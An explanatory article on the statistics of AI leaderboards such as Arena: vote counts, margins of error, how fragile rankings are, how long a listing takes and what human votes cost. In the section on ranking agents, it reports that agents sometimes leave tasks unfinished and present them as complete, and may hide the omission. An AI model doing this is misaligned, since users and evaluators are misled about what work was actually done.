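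Comparing two unreleased variants takes even more votes, because Arena never pairs them in a battle and the gap between them is therefore subject to the errors in both scores. A margin of error of 5 points on the gap requires a margin of about 3.5 points on each score, which takes 37,000 decided votes per variant even under ideal conditions. The total for the pair is 74,000, four times the 18,500 that direct battles would require.

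### The crowded top

In the ordinary November table, which includes ties, the top ten models were within 29 points of each other, which means the first would win about 54% of the time against the tenth. Two new Gemini models account for much of that spread. The Chinese technology site IT之家 summarizes Arena's rankings each week in *AI大模型周榜* (2026). In its summary for the first week of September, before the two Gemini models appeared, the top ten were within 15 points, a win rate of about 52% for the first against the tenth. In November, the models in places 4 to 13 were equally close.

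The models in fifth to eighth place had scores of 1,504, 1,503, 1,502 and 1,501. Reducing the margin of error to 1 point between two of these models would take about 464,000 decided votes in direct battles, and an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point gap would take about 950,000. Claude 3 Opus has 194,909 votes against all its opponents together after more than two years on the site, so Arena can't settle the order of these four models by waiting a little longer.

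Users would hardly notice a 1-point lead, since the higher-rated model wins only about 501 battles in 1,000. But companies advertise their models' ranks, and in the crowded part of the table a small change in score can change a model's rank. The 31 models from 20th to 50th place were within 16 points of each other, so a model that gained one point would pass about two others. Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked 24th with 3,995 votes and a margin of ±10 points, and its rank spread ran from 9th to 50th.

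Adding models makes any two of them harder to tell apart. In simulations where they knew the true strengths, Chiang and colleagues found that, for a fixed number of votes, the 95% intervals grew wider as the number of models rose, because each model received a smaller share. The intervals still contained the true strengths about as often as they should, however many models took part.

Far fewer votes are enough when models differ more. On Arena's front-end programming board in the same September week, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra entered in first place with a score of 1,797 ±24 from 1,199 votes, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was second with 1,762 ±16 from 2,275. The third model scored 1,688. Combining the margins gives about ±29 for the gap between first and second and ±18 for the gap between second and third, so the leads of 35 and 74 points both exceed their margins. One plausible reason for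 the larger gaps is that a person can see at a glance whether a web page works, while two competent replies to an everyday question may be hard to tell apart.

### Categories and languages

A developer who cares about one kind of task would rather consult a leaderboard for that task than the overall one. A task leaderboard uses only the votes on matching prompts, so its margins of error are wider. If those votes make up a share s of the total, the margins grow by a factor of about 1/√s. With a quarter of the votes, they are about twice as wide.

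In one of the narrower category tables that Arena published in mid-November, Gemini 4 Carbon had 605 of its 4,273 votes, or 14%, and its margin was ±25 instead of the ±10 it had with all its votes. Kimi K3.1 Pro had 572 votes and ranked 53rd, with a rank spread from 9th to 110th. A spread that wide shows little more than that the model is neither among the very best nor in the bottom half.

Rankings within a category are less precise than the overall ranking, even when the category is large. Arena's board for software and IT services on 22 November was based on 3,086,586 votes, a third of the total, so its margins should be about 1.7 times as wide as the overall ones. Its top two models were one point apart.

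Rankings are much less precise for languages with fewer votes. In the data that Chiang and colleagues described in early 2024, Chinese accounted for 5% of the conversations, and Russian, German, Spanish, French and Japanese for less than 2% each. Two per cent of 240,000 votes is 4,800. With 50 models and two in each battle, that is about 190 votes per model, which gives a margin of roughly 50 points. The platform has grown a great deal since then, but a new model still starts with no votes, and its developer will wait far longer to learn how it performs in Japanese than in English.

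More boards also mean more chances for a lucky result. If two equal models appeared on 20 boards with separate votes, the chance of a "significant" difference on at least one would be 64%. Arena's categories overlap, which lowers the figure somewhat. Even so, a company that looks through all the categories and then announces first place in one has weaker evidence than its margin suggests.

### What happens when a few votes disappear

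Confidence intervals account for chance, but they don't show whether a conclusion depends on a handful of votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, using public data from Chatbot Arena and several related arenas.

Trying every possible set of votes to remove would take far too long, so the researchers estimated how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models. They then deleted the votes that did most to keep the leader ahead and refitted the scores without them. The refit confirms each reversal they report, but the shortcut may miss smaller sets of votes whose removal would also reverse the ranking.

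Deleting 2 of 57,477 votes on Chatbot Arena moved first place from the January 2024 version of GPT-4 to the November 2023 version. In both votes, the November version had lost to a much weaker model, one ranked 43rd and the other 45th. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a loss that was given a 10% chance lowers a model's score nine times as much as a loss that was given a 90% chance. Deleting three votes changed which models were in the top five.

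The result is less alarming than it sounds, because the two models were nearly tied. For a model with 3,000 battles, erasing one such upset raises the score by roughly a quarter of a point. The November version had more battles than any other model in the data, so each erased upset would have moved its score less, and its deficit must have been well under a point. A gap that small is within the sampling error. When Huang and colleagues deleted 1% of the votes at random, about 575, the same model stayed first in 77 of 100 trials.

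They also tested rankings based on confidence intervals, which let models share a place. These rankings were more stable, but deleting 29 votes (0.05%) still changed the group of models in first place, because a few votes can move a model across the cutoff for sharing a place.

The figures for other collections varied widely:

| Collection | Votes or games deleted to change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|
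| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Basketball (NBA) | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human judges | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

The ranking from MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully written questions, was less fragile than the others. Huang and colleagues suggest that its expert judges and better prompts explain this, and they recommend that arenas filter out uninformative prompts and ask voters how confident they are. These measures may well help, but the size of the gap between first and second place probably matters more than the quality of the votes. MT-bench compares only six models, which leaves less room for near-ties at the top, and the basketball rankings were almost as fragile as Chatbot Arena's even though votes don't decide basketball games.

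Their check is most useful for finding the votes a result depends on, so that somebody can read them. A developer about to choose a variant because of a narrow lead could read the 20 most influential battles in an hour. If most of them are jokes or misclicks, the lead is weak evidence that the variant is better.

### More votes or more voters

The calculations so far treat votes as independent, but Huang and colleagues point out that real votes aren't, since the same person may judge several prompts. The effect on Arena is probably modest because the votes come from so many different people.

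The choice of people for an in-house panel can decide the result. For example, 143 people, as many as produced the Anthropic dataset, might judge two equally good variants, with one person preferring the first variant 55% of the time and another 45%. If preferences typically deviate from an even split by five percentage points, the choice of these 143 people adds a margin of error of nearly 6 rating points to the result. Only recruiting more people reduces this margin, however many times each person votes.

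Anand, Sankar and colleagues (2026) measured how rankings settle as the number of raters grows. For *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation*, they collected more than 120,000 comparisons of seven text-to-speech systems from 1,915 native speakers of ten Indian languages. Unlike Arena's visitors, these raters had passed a listening test and been trained, and they judged readings of 5,357 prepared sentences. The researchers then recalculated the ranking from smaller groups of raters and compared it with the ranking from all raters.

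They measured agreement by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, and set 0.95 as the target. About 100 raters were enough to reach it with seven systems, and about 200 with five. The 95% intervals on the scores were still wide with that many raters, averaging 21 points for seven systems and 17 for five. With 200 raters, it took about 1,000 different sentences for the order of five or seven systems to settle. Adding more sentences after that mostly narrowed the intervals and changed the order little.

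Five systems needed more raters than seven, possibly because the requirement for a "stable" ranking was slightly weaker for the longer list. Swapping two neighbours in a list of seven lowers the correlation only to 0.96, which still passes. The same swap in a list of five lowers it to 0.90, which fails.

The order settled early mainly because the systems were so different. The best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro TTS, finished 323 points above the worst, and all but one of the gaps between neighbours were at least 28 points. By the formula, about 590 direct votes bring the margin down to 28 points. The exception was the gap of about 5 points between ElevenLabs v3 and Sonic 3, which Anand and colleagues still ranked as tied for second after more than 33,000 comparisons of each.

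## Why a ranking takes days or weeks to settle

Arena's visitors cast a limited number of votes each day, and these are split among all the models in battles. How long it takes to collect enough votes to rank a model therefore depends on how many votes come in each day, how many models are in battles and how often Arena picks that model.

### Sharing out a day's votes

If users cast V votes a day and Arena draws models in proportion to their sampling weights, a model with weight w collects about

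2wV / W

votes a day, where W is the sum of all the models' weights. The 2 is there because each battle uses two models. The wait is the number of votes required divided by this rate.

In early 2024 Chiang and colleagues were receiving 1,000 to 2,000 votes a day for about 50 models. At 1,500 votes a day, if all models were sampled equally, each would appear in about 60 counted battles a day and would need 50 days to reach 3,000 votes. It would take 75 days at 1,000 votes a day and 38 days at 2,000.

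A higher sampling weight shortens a new model's wait by showing it more often, which means showing other models less. Under the rules that LMArena (2025) published in May 2025, a new model had five times the ordinary weight until it reached 3,000 votes. With the traffic of early 2024, that would cut the wait from 50 days to about 11. But the same rules gave the ten leading models three times the ordinary weight, so that visitors would often see good models, and this would lengthen the wait to 15 days. If four other new models arrived at the same time, it would grow to 18 days.

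Unless the newcomer had reached the top ten, its weight fell to 1 after 3,000 votes. A new score therefore improves quickly at first and then very slowly. In the simplest version of the example, the first 3,000 votes take 11 days. Halving the margin of error requires another 9,000 votes, which take another 150 days.

Only counted votes help settle a ranking, and many battles don't produce one. By spring 2025, LMArena had served tens of millions of battles but collected just over three million votes. Arena said in July 2025 that its filters removed about 10% of submitted votes for repeated prompts and under 4% for attempts to make a model reveal its name.

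Publishing the ranking used to add a few more days. LMArena updated the table every few days to a week around the end of 2024, according to the update history of its *chatbot-arena-leaderboard* (2025). By 2026 Arena was adding models on most working days, so this delay has nearly disappeared.

### What Arena requires before it lists a model

The platform's early policy, as of May 2024, was to collect votes until a model's rating stabilised, with no set number of votes (LMSYS, 2024). A developer could ask to see the rating one day before everyone else.

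A year later, LMArena set the standard at 3,000 votes, or fewer if the confidence interval was already narrow enough to separate the model from its neighbours. A model far better or far worse than the rest could therefore appear early, while one in a crowded part of the table took longer. If a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel before a release, LMArena would also mark the released model's score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. This partly guards against the bias that comes from publishing the best of many private results.

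In September 2025, Arena replaced this with a "preliminary" tag for any model it tested anonymously before release, even if the developer tested only one. The tag stays until the model has "enough" fresh votes, but Arena doesn't publish a number. The general threshold also became looser, and in its 2026 policy Arena asks for "at least 1,000; typically more".

A thousand votes give a margin of roughly ±20 points. On Arena's text leaderboard in mid-November 2026, 48 models had scores within 20 points of 1,490, so a model with that score after 1,000 votes could belong almost anywhere from 4th to 51st place. Arena nearly always collects more votes than that. Of the 421 models on the board that week, only Molmo 2 8B, a small model from the research institute Ai2, had fewer than 1,000. It had 819, though filters may have removed some of its votes after it was listed.

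### How fast votes arrive now

Arena's text leaderboard gained 50,263 votes between 18 and 22 November 2026, or about 12,600 a day. The average since 5 December 2025, when the leaderboard had 4,722,035 votes, is similar at 12,800 a day. That is more than eight times the rate of early 2024.

The number of models has grown almost as fast as the number of votes. If all 427 were still in battles and Arena drew them equally often, each would get 59 votes a day, almost the same as in 2024. New models collect votes faster today mainly because Arena has retired so many old ones.

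The vote counts of some leading models give a better estimate of the current rate. The last column shows each model's votes divided by the days since it was listed. This slightly overstates the rate for models that began receiving votes before they were listed.

| Model | Listed on text board (2026) | Votes by mid-November | Margin | Votes per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | 9 February | 84,375 | ±3 | 300 |
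| Claude Fable 5 (High) | 10 June | 45,469 | ±4 | 290 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 2 September | 20,511 | ±5 | 270 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 25 September | 15,793 | ±6 | 300 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 30 September | 20,779 | ±5 | 440 |

Whether a ranking takes days or months to settle depends mostly on how small a difference it needs to show. At 300 votes a day, a model reaches 1,000 votes in three or four days and a margin of ±10 in two weeks. A margin of ±5 takes about ten weeks, and ±3 takes about nine months. Reducing the margin on the gap between two unreleased variants to 5 points would take more than five months, because each variant needs about 37,000 decided votes.

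Less prominent models may never get that far. Meta's Muse Glimmer joined the text board on 10 August and had only 3,791 votes three months later, with a margin of ±10. Several other models have stalled at around 4,000 votes, presumably because Arena rarely selects them once their scores are precise enough to publish.

Arena's total vote count is a poor guide to how long a ranking takes to settle. Arena reported 82 million votes in June, which averages about 70,000 a day since launch, over five times what the text board receives. The text board accounts for about nine million of the total. Codesota's *The Arena Ledger* (2026) gives March totals for several smaller boards: 716,000 votes for vision, 248,000 for search, 210,000 for code and 44,000 for documents. Image and video contests are much bigger. OpenEnvision Lab's *Multimodal Arena* (2026) put the total for its image, video and vision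 rankings at 28 million in February, including votes from another platform, Artificial Analysis. Together, these counts make up less than half of the 82 million. Later growth and votes that count towards no board, such as those from Side by Side mode, may explain part of the difference.

Second-hand totals for the text board can also be badly out of date. Codesota's figure was "800K+". MUFG's *ArenaAI global ranking of top 40 AI language models* (2026), a Japanese bank's summary from April, gave 3.5 million votes, although the board had passed 4.7 million four months earlier. A developer can estimate a wait from the difference between the relevant board's vote counts on two dates.

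### From release to first listing

A new model now usually gets its first listing on a popular board within days of its release. The table compares the release dates of four Anthropic models with the dates Arena first added a version of each to four of its boards. The first three release dates come from the research organisation Epoch AI, and the fourth comes from Kryukov and Petrov (2026), who tested Fable 5.1 the day after it came out.

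| Model | Release (2026) | Text | Code | Vision | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February | 1 day | 1 day | 54 days | 21 days |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 1 day | 1 day | 4 days | 11 days |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 1 day | 1 day | 1 day | 6 days |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | 1 day | 1 day | 12 days | 42 days |

For text and code, then, the wait for a ranking has fallen from weeks to a day. But the examples are flagship models from one company, and even that company's models don't always appear so quickly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. It was still missing from the text board on 18 November and was in eighth place on 22 November, so it took between 9 and 13 days to appear.

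OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol joined the code board on 10 July and the text board three weeks later. Claude Opus 5 was on the text board by 27 July but reached the search board only on 13 October, along with seven other models. Since eight models arrived on the same day, slow voting probably doesn't fully explain the delay. Arena also decides when to start testing a model on each board and when to publish the results, and we can't tell from the listing dates how much of a delay came from those decisions and how much from collecting votes.

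On the search board, slow voting alone would cause a long wait. The board had 109,629 votes on 3 December 2025 (LMArena's *Search Arena*, 2025) and 247,944 on 25 February 2026 (Arena, 2026). That is about 1,650 a day, close to the whole platform's rate in early 2024. Each vote compares two models, so if 22 models shared the votes equally, each would get 150 a day and need 20 days to reach 3,000. The search version of Claude Opus 4.6 had 3,607 votes 20 days after the model's release, or 180 a day, so the simple formula is fairly accurate here.

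Categories within the text board can take even longer. Arena Expert, a ranking based on the hardest 5.5% of prompts, opened in November 2025 with the thinking version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in first place. That model had been on the text board for 33 days but had only 562 expert votes, about 17 a day, and its score had a margin of ±26. At that rate, a model needs about two months to collect 1,000 votes.

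French is an extreme case. In December 2025 Arena's French ranking was based on 52,096 votes, about 1.1% of the text total. The first-place model had only 179 of those votes, and its score had a margin of error of ±47, with a rank spread from 1st to 38th. A model that gets 300 text votes a day would get about three in French. It would need ten months to reach 1,000 French votes, and its developer would probably have replaced it by then.

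### Ranked on launch day

Arena can rank a model on the day of its release because people have already been voting on it under a codename. According to Arena's *March 2026* (2026), the image model "nano-banana" appeared on the site on 12 August 2025. Google released it publicly on 26 August, and Arena added it to two leaderboards the same day, after two weeks of voting.

A listing one day after release is weaker evidence that a model was tested before release. If about 90 models share the text votes, as 300 votes a day per model roughly implies, a new model with five times the ordinary weight could collect some 1,300 votes in its first day. That would meet Arena's minimum but would be too few for a precise score.

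When a developer tests a model before launch, the wait for votes becomes part of its own schedule. The votes apply to the version people tried, so the team has to finish that version and leave it unchanged while the votes come in. Arena requires developers that want a ranking before their model is fully available to confirm in writing that the released model will be identical to the tested one, and to release it within two weeks of the score. Any late improvement to the model restarts the count, so a team that is still training has to weigh that delay against what it might learn from the votes.

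Unreleased models also have to share a limited number of votes, because at most 80% of battles may include one. On the text board's current traffic, that allows about 10,000 of these battles a day, enough to give ten variants 1,000 votes each in a day if nobody else is testing. By spring 2025 the platform had run more than 300 pre-release tests.

After launch, there is a second wait while a model collects the fresh votes needed to remove its preliminary tag. Arena logs the day it lists a model but not the day it drops the tag, so its changelog doesn't show how long this usually takes. The limited evidence suggests it takes weeks. Two xAI image models, Grok Imagine and Grok Imagine Pro, joined the text-to-image board on 7 February 2026. Later that month, OpenEnvision Lab still listed both as preliminary, with 11,585 and 13,012 votes. It is unclear how many of those votes came after release,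 but the tag evidently doesn't mean that a score is based on few votes.

In another case, Arena ranked OpenAI's image model gpt-image-2 on 21 April 2026 and updated the score on 5 May, explaining that the new score reflected its full user base. People who vote in a model's first days may differ from later voters.

### Why a settled score still moves

More votes narrow the interval around a score, but the score can still change. In December 2025 Grok 4.1 Thinking had 1,481 points on the text board, 10 more than the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.5. By mid-November 2026 it had 1,465 and was 9 points behind. The margins in the two tables combine to about ±12, so chance in the votes would not easily produce a swing of 19 points. Over the same period, Claude Sonnet 4.5's thinking version gained 8 points and GPT-5.1 (High) lost 2. Arena has published the full history of its leaderboards as a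 dataset, with a date for every entry, so anyone can trace other models the same way.

New opponents can change a model's score even if voters' opinions of the old pairs stay the same. Suppose a model wins 60% of its battles against each of five equally strong older models, which puts it 70 points above them. Five new models then arrive, and each beats both the first model and the older ones 60% of the time. If every pair meets equally often, the best fit now puts the first model only about 38 points above the older ones, although it still beats them 60% of the time. No set of scores can match all these win rates, because scores that matched the first model's results against both groups would imply that the new models beat the older ones more than 60% of the time.

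The questions also change. When Arena began to count votes from converted direct chats, it warned that scores could shift slightly. A single popular model can also change the mix of questions. When nano-banana drew many new users to the site in 2025, some of them asked for pictures on boards where the models couldn't make any. Arena had to filter those prompts out of the vision rankings and then the text rankings.

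Such filters also apply to old votes, so a change in method can alter the score of a model that no longer appears in battles. When Arena narrowed its definition of a coding prompt in October 2025, it recalculated the whole category. It rebuilt its data processing in January 2026 and found only minimal changes in rank, but warned of larger shifts for models with few votes. Claude 3 Opus had 196,368 votes in December 2025 and 194,909 eleven months later, presumably because the stricter filters had discarded some. The loss was less than 1% of its votes, and its score was 1,322 both times.

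Finally, the model behind a name may change. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, called it risky to build software on OpenAI's "chatgpt-4o-latest" because the company tended to change the model without warning. Arena usually lists dated versions separately. In March 2026, it added a date to the name of an older Grok image model and used the plain name for the current one. This works only if somebody notices the change. Even the same model can behave differently on another company's servers, and in August 2026 Arena replaced the scores of two Nvidia image models after switching to Nvidia's own service.

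### How long a leader lasts

A model often loses first place before its score is precise. Smith, writing for the website Aigazine, reports an LMArena analysis of every leading model since mid-2023. The average leader had recently kept first place for about 35 days. Most leaders dropped out of the top five within five months and out of the top ten after about seven. At early 2024 traffic and with equal sampling, a model would have needed more than 35 days to collect 3,000 votes. At today's 300 votes a day, a model collects about 10,500 in 35 days, which gives a margin of about ±6.

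Some leaders in 2026 have lasted longer. Claude Opus 4.6 joined the text board in early February and was still first in MUFG's table on 8 April. Claude Fable 5, listed in June, was first on Arena's board in September with 1,506 points. Opus 4.6 was one point behind, seven months after its release, and was seventh in November. Slower turnover leaves more time to collect the votes needed to separate the leading models, but it also suggests that the newer ones are only slightly better at what voters reward. By mid-November, Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 had nearly 130,000 votes combined and were still one point apart, with margins of ±4 and ±3.

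## What human votes cost and how to need fewer of them

Arena doesn't pay its voters, but someone still has to pay for generating the two answers in each comparison, running the site and filtering out careless votes. A developer with its own panel also pays the judges, and their wages are usually the largest expense. The cost of a ranking then depends mostly on how long each vote takes, because establishing even a modest lead takes thousands of votes.

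### Paying people to judge

Chiang and colleagues had graduate students at Berkeley judge 160 of the site's battles again. The students checked the facts in each answer with a search engine, which took three to five minutes per battle. At four minutes each, 160 battles take one person almost 11 hours.

Asplund's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* reports that Mercor, a company that supplies expert graders to AI developers, charges $60 to $200 an hour for doctors, lawyers and people with PhDs, so a four-minute check costs about $4 to $13. The table below also includes a general rater who costs $15 an hour with fees and takes two minutes per comparison. Both of those figures are assumptions and should be replaced if a real quote is available. The last two columns multiply each price per vote by the number of votes needed for an 80% chance of detecting a gap, which is 2,400 for a 20-point gap and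 38,000 for a 5-point gap.

| Judge | One verdict | 20-point gap | 5-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rater, $15 an hour, 2 minutes | $0.50 | $1,200 | $19,000 |
| Expert, $60 an hour, 4 minutes | $4.00 | $9,600 | $152,000 |
| Expert, $200 an hour, 4 minutes | $13.33 | $32,000 | $507,000 |

If judges can call a tie, and do so as often as Arena's voters, the total cost of the votes rises by about 30%. Recruiting judges adds to that. The Indian speech study by Anand and colleagues used 1,915 raters who had passed a listening test. If screening each of them took 15 minutes at $15 an hour, it would have cost about $7,200 in total.

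Votes from careful judges are more informative. In the battles that the students rechecked, Arena's voters had preferred GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-3.5 Turbo 76.3% of the time, while the two experts preferred it 82.5% and 89.4% of the time. On Arena's scale, that is a lead of about 200 points for the voters and 270 to 370 for the experts. The number of votes needed falls with the square of the gap, so if experts magnify small gaps in the same proportion, they need somewhere between a third and three-fifths as many votes. That is a guess from a small sample, and even if it holds, a $4 expert vote costs eight times as much as a 50-cent one, so experts are a poor buy for everyday chat. They are worth the money on questions where a general rater can't tell which answer is right.

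*MixEval* (2024), a paper on a cheaper kind of benchmark, estimated that evaluating a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on Chatbot Arena cost about $2,936. The estimate was based on the number of votes the model had received, with the tokens doubled because two models answer every prompt, plus a price for the human judgements. OpenAI charged $1.50 per million tokens for that model's output, so generating the text for even a million battles would have cost little more than $1,000. Nearly all of the $2,936 must therefore have been the value of the voters' time, which nobody paid for.

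### Who pays for a free vote

Visitors to Arena get free use of models they would otherwise have to pay for. Scale AI's rival arena makes the same offer. In Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025), a Scale product manager says its unpaid voters see it as a perk to use models that typically cost hundreds of dollars a month. Arena also lets visitors try unreleased models under codenames.

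Offering free answers in exchange for votes has become more expensive as models generate more text. In the 2024 data, an average battle produced about 700 tokens of answers, which would cost one cent at $15 per million tokens. Many current models reason at length before they reply, and providers charge for those tokens too. If an answer now takes 2,000 tokens, including reasoning, a battle costs 6 cents at the same price. Arena collects only one vote for every eight or nine conversations but has to serve them all, so the text generated per vote costs between 25 and 50 cents, depending on how many of the conversations involve two models. On these assumptions, a free vote costs about as much as one from the general rater in the table.

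Sponsors helped cover such costs early on. Chiang and colleagues thank Kaggle, Together AI and Hugging Face, among others, and acknowledge partial support from companies including Google and Microsoft. Investors later covered part of the costs. When the company raised money in January 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) listed operating the platform among the uses of the new capital. A provider that lends Arena an unreleased model presumably pays some of the cost of running that model.

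Unpaid voters also need checking because nobody has vetted them. Chiang and colleagues designed an automatic test that compares each vote with earlier votes on the same pair of models and calculates how unusual it is. People differ, so one unusual vote is weak evidence. The test therefore combines the results across a user's votes and flags the user when the combined result is unlikely to be chance. The checks happen at five random points during the user's first 100 votes, so that users can't predict them.

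At its stricter setting, the test caught 13 of 25 users who had been picked out by hand for sending gibberish or typing "hi" a hundred times, and it wrongly flagged one of 25 ordinary users. The bad users it missed behaved normally some of the time. The test costs almost nothing, but the bad votes it lets through add to the cost of a ranking even if they favour no model. If 10% of votes are random, every measured gap shrinks by about 10%, and detecting it takes 23% more votes.

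### What Arena charges developers

Arena earns more than its costs from the companies whose models it tests. Customers of its paid service, AI Evaluations, get detailed results based on the site's votes, samples of the underlying feedback for checking those results, and a contract that commits Arena to a delivery date. The delivery date matters to a team planning a release because votes can arrive slowly. Arena promised flexible pricing for nonprofits and for developers of open-weight models, whose files anyone can download.

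Asplund reports that developers pay according to how many battles, votes and prompts they use. SiliconANGLE put the annualised rate of this spending at more than $30 million in January 2026, and Angelopoulos announced in late June that it had passed $100 million. An annualised figure projects a recent period over a year, so this doesn't mean that $100 million had been received. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, notes that the chief executive acknowledges that the income depends on consumption and isn't recurring. If developers test fewer variants next year, this income will fall.

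There is no public price per vote, but LMArena's totals allow a rough estimate. In January it counted 50 million votes since the previous May, when the total had been about 3 million. By late June the total was 82 million, which means it had added about 5 million votes a month since January. At $100 million a year, revenue is $8.3 million a month, or roughly $1.70 per vote. Customers probably pay more than that for each vote they use, because many votes involve no paying customer's model, but they are also buying analysis and samples of conversations.

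At $1.70 per vote, the 2,400 votes needed for a 20-point gap would cost about $4,100, and the 38,000 needed for a 5-point gap would cost about $65,000, if the two models battle each other directly. Arena never pairs two unreleased variants, so comparing them takes four times as many votes, and the 5-point comparison would cost about $260,000. A developer comparing two of its own variants can get the same precision from general raters for less than a tenth of that, but loses Arena's range of users and prompts.

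### When one verdict takes an hour

All these prices depend on a judge being able to read both answers in a few minutes. In OpenAI's GDPval, a test published in 2025, models produce longer work, such as legal briefs, spreadsheets and slide decks, across 44 occupations. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average. Experts from the same occupation compared two pieces of work at a time without knowing who or what produced them, and each comparison took more than an hour on average.

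At Mercor's rates, a verdict that takes an hour costs $60 to $200. Establishing a 20-point gap would cost $144,000 to $480,000, and establishing a 5-point gap would cost $2.3 million to $7.6 million. One verdict on each of the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public would cost only $13,000 to $44,000, but 220 votes leave a margin of error of about ±46 points. Evaluations of long professional tasks can therefore show that one model is well ahead of another, but can rarely rank models that are close.

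Running the models also costs more on agent tasks. Arena runs many of these tasks in Agent Mode, which supplies the data for Agent Arena. According to Arena, a typical task takes several minutes and a few exchanges, while a long one, such as turning a web tool into a mobile app, can take a user several hours. In mid-August, the leading models on Arena's (2026) agent leaderboard cost between $0.74 and $1.78 per task. The autumn figures in Arena's *Net Improvement x Cost/task from real Agent Mode tasks* show median costs per task ranging from $0.01 for GPT-6 Luna at its lowest setting to $4.12 for GPT-6 Astra and $6.17 for Claude Opus 5.5, both at their highest settings.

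A battle between those last two would use about $10 of computing, so 2,400 battles would cost about $25,000. The actual total would be higher, because these figures are medians and a few very long tasks raise the average. The user would also have to supervise two agents through the same job, which few people would do for free.

### Ranking agents without battles

So Arena gives each user of Agent Mode one agent and watches how the work goes. Arena launched the ranking with five signals:

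- whether the user marks the task as a success or a failure
- whether the user's messages contain more praise than complaint
- whether the agent carries out a correction to the user's satisfaction
- how many further commands the agent needs to recover after one of its commands fails
- whether the agent tries to use a tool that doesn't exist

The last two require nothing from the user, and the second and third come from messages the user would have written anyway. One week produced 160,480 tasks, or about 23,000 a day, nearly twice the number of votes on the text board, though not every task yields every signal.

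To turn signals into a ranking, Arena assigns models to sessions at random. For each signal, a model's score is

(average outcome in sessions with this model) − (average outcome across all models)

where each model counts equally in the second average. Random assignment does the job that anonymous pairing does in a battle. Some users are generous with praise and others bring impossible tasks, but every model gets its share of both, so over many sessions these differences cancel. Arena gives recent sessions more weight, computes a ranking for each signal and averages the five. It calls the result net improvement. On the autumn list, Claude Opus 5.5 had +20.35% and GPT-6 Luna at its lowest setting had −4.80%.

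The method needs one run per observation, while a battle needs two, and nobody has to set aside time to judge. But it doesn't directly compare two agents' work on the same task, so differences between tasks and users add noise that a battle would have removed, and averaging out that noise takes more sessions. The equal weighting is also debatable, since an invented tool name counts as much as the user's verdict on the whole job.

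More seriously, users can approve work without noticing that it's unfinished. Arena found that agents sometimes leave out part of a task and present the result as complete. Random assignment can't correct for an agent that hides such omissions better than its rivals. GDPval's experts are slow and expensive because they look for them. On 18 November 2026, Arena revised its signals and introduced an Agent Arena Index. According to Arena, the index still combines users' explicit feedback with signs from the session.

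### Choosing the pairs that need votes

Where votes remain the measure, there are ways to get by with fewer. One is to show voters the pairs about which the least is known. Chiang and colleagues worked out a rule for this. If the results for a pair have spread s and the pair has n votes, the standard error of its win rate is about s/√n. One more vote would reduce it by

s/√n − s/√(n + 1)

and the rule draws each pair with a probability proportional to that reduction. Take two evenly matched pairs, one with 25 votes and one with 100. Another vote reduces the standard error by about 0.19 percentage points for the first pair and 0.025 for the second, so the rule draws the first about eight times as often. It also favours close pairs over lopsided ones, because their results vary more.

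Chiang and colleagues tested the rule in a simulation, with model strengths fitted to 213,576 real votes. Estimating the win rates between pairs of models to a set precision took 6,800 votes with random pairing and 4,400 with the adaptive rule, or 35% fewer. Estimating the models' Bradley-Terry scores took 17,200 votes with random pairing and 16,400 with the adaptive rule, only 5% fewer. The intervals in this second test were wide, at about 52 points from end to end.

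The results probably differ because a Bradley-Terry fit also uses votes against common opponents to compare a pair with few votes of its own, so the choice of the next pair matters less. The 5% figure is more relevant to Arena because a leaderboard publishes scores.

The rule assumes that win rates stay the same while votes come in, and its intervals are valid only if every pair always has some chance of being shown. The fit must also weight each vote to correct for the uneven sampling. Adaptive pairing does nothing for a developer with two variants, because there is only one pair.

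### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

In a fixed test, the team sets the number of votes in advance, based on the smallest gap it cares about. If the real gap is large, most of those votes are unnecessary. But stopping at the first promising result produces too many false winners. Sequential tests solve this problem by using a standard of proof that holds however often someone checks the results. Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues (2026), researchers at Google and the University of Southern California, base a ranking method on a sequential test in *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons*.

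Their test works like betting. A gambler starts with $1 and bets on variant B before every vote. The size of the bet depends on a number v between 0.5 and 1. If B wins the vote, the gambler's money is multiplied by 2v, and if B loses, by 2(1 − v). With v at 0.6, a win turns $1 into $1.20 and a loss into $0.80. When the two variants are equally good, the gambler neither gains nor loses on average.

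The test declares B the winner when the gambler reaches $20. In a fair game, the chance of ever getting from $1 to $20 is at most 1 in 20. If it were higher, a gambler who stopped at $20 would profit on average, which is impossible in a fair game. If B is worse, the chance is lower still. This limit applies to the whole game, so the team can check the money after every vote and still have at most a 5% chance of wrongly declaring B the winner.

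Suppose B wins 60% of the votes. After 100 votes, 60 wins and 40 losses leave the gambler with about $7.50. After 150 votes, 90 wins and 60 losses leave about $20.50, and the test stops. Because nobody knows in advance which variant is better, a second gambler bets on A with the same stakes, and the first to reach $20 decides the result. The test sets the size of each bet from the win rate in the votes so far.

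With the best possible bet, the average number of votes before stopping is roughly the logarithm of 20 divided by the average growth per vote in the logarithm of the gambler's money. That is about 29,000 votes for a 5-point gap, 1,800 for a 20-point gap and 20 for a 200-point gap. A test that has to estimate the best bet as votes come in needs more. A fixed test designed for a 5-point gap takes 38,000 votes, so the reduction in votes is moderate if the real gap is that small and very large if it is 20 points or more.

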